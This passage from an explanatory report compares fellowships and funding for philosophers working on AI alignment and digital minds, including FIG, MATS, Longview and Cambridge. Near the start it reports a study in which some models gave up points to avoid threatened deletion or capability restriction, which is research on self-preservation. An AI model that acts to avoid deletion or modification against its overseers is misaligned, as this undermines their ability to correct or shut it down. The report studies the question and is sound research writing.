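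Eight models each played six versions of the game, making 48 combinations. In 23, the model's choices changed by a statistically significant amount as the penalty or reward grew. Only five combinations, or 10.4 per cent, met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any level of deletion above zero but ignored most other penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the threat of deletion up to level 4 and avoided it from level 5.

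The researchers tested whether the models avoided penalties only to earn more points later. They told the models that it was the final round, which removed any reason to protect future scores. The models' choices in that round did not fit a purely strategic explanation.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, but their experiment only weakly supports this. A model that always chooses 3 is following its instructions, and a system that cared strongly about following instructions would do the same. The standard for coherence was also strict. A model failed if its choices reversed direction even slightly anywhere across the eleven levels, which could easily happen by chance with 50 runs per level. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, but the researchers still classed this as a weak trade-off.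 The study gives better evidence that models respond very differently to different threats.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Dung and a co-author got a more positive result from a different test. They compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment, and the two generally matched. In a second experiment, the models' answers usually changed when the researchers altered the conditions, although some kinds of consistency remained. A model can therefore act on its stated preferences in one setting without having preferences that hold across settings. No public evidence shows that FIG fellows took part in this study.

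### Public opinion and research ethics

Lucius Caviola's project examined what people think about AI sentience and rights. Fellows would run online surveys, analyse the data and write a report, so they needed experience with survey software and statistics more than training in philosophy. Public opinion may influence how societies treat AI systems long before experts agree about consciousness.

As an example of such research, Mikaelson and colleagues cite Anthis and colleagues' survey of 3,500 Americans between 2021 and 2023. Twenty per cent thought some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it.

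Caviola has also surveyed 67 experts, in a 2025 study listed by Parrack. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20 per cent chance that they will exist by 2030. It is unclear whether FIG fellows worked on this survey or on any of Caviola's later studies.

Jeff Sebo of New York University, who was not on the Spring 2025 list, led a team of FIG fellows and university collaborators in another round. One of the fellows described three projects:

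- **Research ethics.** The team planned a framework for research on digital minds, based on the rules for research on humans and animals. It was to guide researchers and policymakers before anyone could be confident that such minds existed.
- **Individuation.** This project asked how to count digital minds. If a company runs one model in a million conversations at once, there might be one mind, a million or none, and the answer affects how many beings have interests to protect.
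- **Embodiment.** The team asked whether an AI system could have a body in a meaningful sense without a biological one. The answer bears on Mogensen's question about emotion and on theories that tie consciousness to control of a body.

The fellow expected the ethics project to lead to a public report with practical recommendations. No finished work from any of the three projects appears to be public so far.

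### The closure of the Global Priorities Institute

Four of the six leads of sentience projects in Spring 2025 (Butlin, Saad, Caviola and Mogensen) worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) includes sections on which beings have morally significant minds and on how to prepare for living alongside digital minds.

The institute has since closed. *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, a directory from the British charity PRISM, mentions the closure but gives no date or reason. It reports that work on these topics at Oxford has continued mainly in the philosophy faculty, and it lists Saad as a senior research fellow there. Butlin became senior research lead at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, and also mentors researchers through MATS, another training programme. Caviola became an assistant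 professor at Cambridge.

Mogensen has moved to the London School of Economics. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that Mogensen and Teruji Thomas will lead a new Global Priorities Research Group there, with $5.3 million from Good Ventures. The group will mainly study the large-scale challenges of transformative AI, but also consider how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. The University of Toronto has started an Artificial Consciousness Initiative with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy. Both groups were hiring postdoctoral researchers in October 2026.

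All four Oxford leads therefore still work in places where they could supervise fellows, and the new groups may produce more leads. FIG can now look for leads at several institutions, so it is less vulnerable if one closes. But it still depends on the decisions of a few funders. Good Ventures has also paid for FIG's mentorship programme, and Longview employs FIG's founder.

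## How the fellowship compares with other routes for philosophers

The closest counterpart to FIG's philosophy projects was a fellowship that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2023. Its fellows each received $60,000 to work full-time on the conceptual problems of AI safety for about seven months. That is roughly 1,200 hours, at least ten times what FIG asked of its Spring 2025 fellows. The organisers mainly wanted people who had a doctorate in philosophy or were studying for one, but would consider an undergraduate with a lot of research experience. Some fellows were more senior. Cameron Kirk-Giannini, for instance, is an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*.

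According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote eighteen papers, on topics including corrigibility and what might happen if several powerful AI systems compete. They also set up a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* and won $50,000 for a workshop with technical researchers. One of the drafts was Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem", an early step towards the proposal for shutdownable agents. Thornley later supervised fellows at FIG.

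The organisers hoped to repeat the programme the following year if it went well. In late 2026 the Center still listed only the 2023 cohort, so the fellowship has probably not run again. The main programmes now open to philosophers also take people from other fields, and most focus on AI sentience.

### AI welfare research at MATS

MATS is a full-time research fellowship in AI safety. Most of its work is technical, but it also has mentors in AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests and how to protect them. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the terms for the January to April 2027 round. Fellows work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. They receive $1,600 a week ($19,200 in total), plus housing, travel and weekday meals. Some mentors accept remote fellows, and MATS may let an exceptionally strong candidate with other serious commitments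 work 20 hours a week.

MATS uses "stream" for the research agenda of one or more mentors, so a MATS stream is closer to a FIG project than to a FIG stream. Patrick Butlin has supervised people in both programmes. Butlin set the topic of the literature summary at FIG, but invites MATS applicants to propose projects and says that an original proposal can make an application stand out. Possible questions for MATS projects include whether a language model's assistant persona could be a moral patient, and whether an agent without consciousness could be one.

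Butlin expects more of MATS fellows. According to MATS's *Patrick Butlin*, applicants for philosophy projects must show "near-professional skills", and published papers help. In an earlier notice, MATS asked only for a strong background in a relevant area. Butlin now offers one or two hours of individual meetings a week.

Dillon Plunkett, chief scientist at Butlin's organisation, Eleos AI, runs another stream in Boston. Its fellows run experiments, for example on when a model's stated preferences differ from its choices. According to MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, applicants must be able to run experiments quickly, and a philosophy background helps but is not required. Plunkett was once a fellow at the AI company Anthropic. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Anthropic's own programme planned to take on some fellows in model welfare in 2026. Butlin's stream is more realistic for philosophers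 who do not code.

MATS also has a longer application process than FIG, where people applied to a particular project and had an interview. The first stage at MATS includes two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Successful applicants then apply to individual streams, and mentors may add interviews and work tests. Applications for the 2027 round closed in September 2026, but MATS has moved to three rounds a year.

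### Shorter and part-time programmes

The Cambridge Digital Minds Fellowship brought 15 people together for a week in August 2026. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge University)* describes two days on philosophical and technical foundations, led by Derek Shiller, and two on policy, public communication and other social questions. Fellows spent another day planning a project and their next career steps, then joined senior researchers at a strategy workshop. The organisers particularly wanted early-career academics in philosophy. A week is enough to find a good question and meet people who work on it, but not to write a paper.

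Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of future sentient beings, ran an eight-week project incubator in spring 2026. Participants could join a project led by one of 39 mentors or propose their own. Because the incubator took only about five hours a week, or 40 hours overall, its organisers accepted a polished draft or prototype if it came with a clear plan for finishing the work. In May, *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* presented 20 projects on AI and animal welfare, after a first day on digital minds and other subjects.

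Neuromatch, which runs online courses in neuroscience and related fields, has a longer part-time programme. *AI Sentience Scholars* describes a cohort of eight to ten people who worked about 200 hours in total from June to December 2026. Scholars joined projects that Neuromatch had chosen, and the programme favours empirical work. They could apply for a stipend of up to $5,000 and up to $3,000 for project costs. The cohort was due to meet in Nairobi in early December.

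The Future Impact Group's requirements varied more because each lead set their own. In its Spring 2025 list, Hammond welcomed talented undergraduates near the end of their degrees, while Mogensen wanted doctoral students, postdocs or faculty. Most leads chose the topic, but Dung invited applicants to propose one.

| Programme | Time | Place | Pay | Usual level | Who chooses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
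| FIG, 2025 | 12 weeks; 5–10 hours a week in spring, at least 8 in winter | Remote | Varies; no general stipend | Mostly postgraduate | Usually the lead |
| MATS, early 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | Usually Berkeley or London | $19,200 plus housing, travel and meals | Near-professional for Butlin's philosophy projects | Mentor and fellow together |
| Cambridge, August 2026 | One week | Cambridge | £1,000 plus travel and accommodation | Graduate student to early-career academic, or professional | The fellow plans a project |
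| Sentient Futures, spring 2026 | 8 weeks, about 5 hours a week | Remote | None advertised | No fixed level | Mentor or participant |
| Neuromatch, 2026 | 6 months, about 8 hours a week | Remote, with a meeting in Nairobi | Up to $8,000 in support, by application | Master's to early postdoc | Neuromatch |

### The case for and against part-time remote research

A part-time fellowship lets people keep their job or continue their degree. When the Center for AI Safety announced its 2023 fellowship, one interested doctoral student doubted whether taking seven months off was possible. The organisers confirmed that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. A FIG fellow can work on a thesis for most of the week, and sometimes the fellowship project overlaps with it. Butlin wrote in the notice for the literature project that it might especially suit students whose research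 degrees covered related subjects, so their reading could count towards both.

Remote work also removes the cost of moving and most visa problems. MATS can arrange visas for Berkeley, but people who need one cannot work part-time there, and MATS does not offer visa support for London. Mehta and Dawes designed FIG for people whom these conditions exclude. FIG also lets people test their interest in the research for twelve weeks, giving up some evenings and weekends but keeping their jobs.

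The fellowship's main drawback is its limited hours. A FIG fellow working 8 hours a week does 96 hours in a round, compared with 480 at MATS. Philosophical work is hard to divide into short sessions, because a philosopher has to keep many objections in mind and often start again when one succeeds. Fellows who already know their subject well have the best chance of finishing an original paper in that time.

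Fellows who work remotely also have less contact with other researchers. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet a research manager weekly. MATS encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers their daily conversations with each other a core part of the programme. FIG's coworking sessions and events provide some of this contact, but a fellow whose lead mainly sends written comments could go weeks without talking through an argument with anyone.

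Part-time work often continues after the round ends, as it did with "Agentic Inequality". MATS offers selected fellows a funded extension of 6 or 12 months, and recently accepted about 80 per cent of those who applied for one. FIG has not advertised an equivalent, so its fellows may have to finish a paper unpaid.

Low or uncertain pay also limits who can take part in FIG, although its part-time format makes the field more accessible to people with other commitments. Part-time research is manageable for someone with a salary or a doctoral grant, but others may find it easier to work full-time at MATS, which pays the equivalent of $40 an hour and provides housing.

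### Longview's career development fellowships

For people working on digital minds, Longview Philanthropy's 2026 Digital Minds Career Development Fellowships could pay for work that continues after a FIG round. FIG has a supporting role in the scheme, although listings described it as a partnership with FIG. Longview says in its *Request for Proposals* that FIG will "facilitate networking opportunities" and help to review applications. An earlier scheme, described in Longview's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, had two other funders and no announced role for FIG.

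Longview's fellowships support people for a few months to a year while they move into work on digital minds. Longview sets each stipend according to the fellowship's length, the local cost of living and the person's experience. Fellows may also get access to computing power, and Longview pays for them to attend an annual summit at New York University. They can use the time for a degree, postdoctoral research, independent study or a low-paid internship, and academics can use the money to buy time away from teaching.

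Successful applicants are typically degree students or people who already have a mentor. Longview gives the example of a MATS or FIG participant who wants to continue working with the same mentor. It prioritizes people who could not easily do the work without the money. FIG therefore helps review applications for a scheme that its own fellows are encouraged to enter, which gives it useful knowledge of some candidates but also a possible conflict of interest.

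Philosophers had fewer options in the rest of Longview's 2026 funding round. Its better-paid research fellowships, worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year, were for people with doctorates or equivalent experience in technical subjects, law, medicine or applied social science. Longview directed people from other backgrounds to its project grants and the career development fellowships. It also said it was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind than work on practical strategy, on what makes an experience good or bad, or on how society should respond to AI systems.

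Applications for all three types of funding closed on 24 July 2026. The career development fellowships covered only work on digital minds, so a FIG fellow with an unfinished paper on decision theory would need to find money elsewhere.

### The evidence that FIG helps careers

In its autumn 2024 call, *Future Impact Group's Fellowship is now accepting applications!*, FIG reported that alumni had received offers from OpenAI, GovAI and the UK's AI policy team. It also said participants had co-written papers under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Past participants said the fellowship gave them research experience, a clearer career direction and useful contacts.

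These examples are encouraging, but FIG did not say how many people received offers, what the offers were for, or whether any of the recipients had worked on philosophy. A paper under consideration has not yet passed review, and these conferences reject most submissions. FIG does not appear to have published an impact report or had an outside evaluation.

Readers cannot tell whether success is common without knowing the total number of fellows, since three offers would be an excellent record for ten fellows but a poor one for 300.

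Even a high success rate would not show that the fellowship caused the success. FIG selects people with good records, many of whom would probably have found work in the field anyway. If 20 out of 50 fellows get a job in the field within a year, and 20 out of 50 applicants whom FIG narrowly rejected do too, the fellowship probably made no difference to their chances. If only 10 of the rejected applicants do, the fellowship may account for about 10 of the fellows' jobs. FIG could make this comparison more reliable by choosing at random among applicants it considered equally good.

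MATS provides a more informative figure, reporting that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Because the figure covers all those alumni, MATS cannot have picked out only its successes. But the figure also lacks a comparison group, and MATS is highly selective, so it does not show how many of them would have entered the field without the programme.

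It is also hard to credit one programme for a person's career when people attend several. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine other AI fellowships, including those at MATS and GovAI, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Omer Bilgin completed three, including FIG's, and when someone with that record gets a job, all three programmes can list it as a success.

Published work is better evidence of what fellows can gain. Bilgin and Luhan Mikaelson are named authors of research that grew out of FIG projects, and an employer or admissions committee can read it. These two cases show that a fellow can finish with a substantial publication, but not how often this happens or whether the publication led to a job.

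### Which applicants each route suits

FIG is a good choice for a graduate student or professional who has a day a week free and has found a project close to their interests. The choice of lead matters more than the programme's name, because the lead largely determines the supervision, the topic and the chance of a joint paper. Before accepting, applicants should ask whether the lead will keep working with them after the twelve weeks.

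FIG is especially useful for philosophers interested in alignment. The Cambridge, Sentient Futures and Neuromatch programmes mostly concern sentience and welfare, so someone who wants to work on corrigibility or decision theory has fewer alternatives. MATS has a theory track, but it normally requires twelve weeks of full-time work.

MATS makes more sense for philosophers who already have publications, an idea of their own and three free months. Its funding and possible extension give them a realistic chance of finishing a paper. People who are curious about digital minds but have no project yet would get more from a week like the one in Cambridge. The Sentient Futures incubator suits people with a small, practical project in mind who do not need to be paid. Neuromatch is better for philosophers who want to work with neuroscientists or computer scientists and can commit for six months.

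People with doctorates may not need this kind of fellowship. Weinberg reports that the new research group at the London School of Economics will also do foundational work on value and rational choice. A postdoctoral position there or in Toronto offers a salary and much more time for research.
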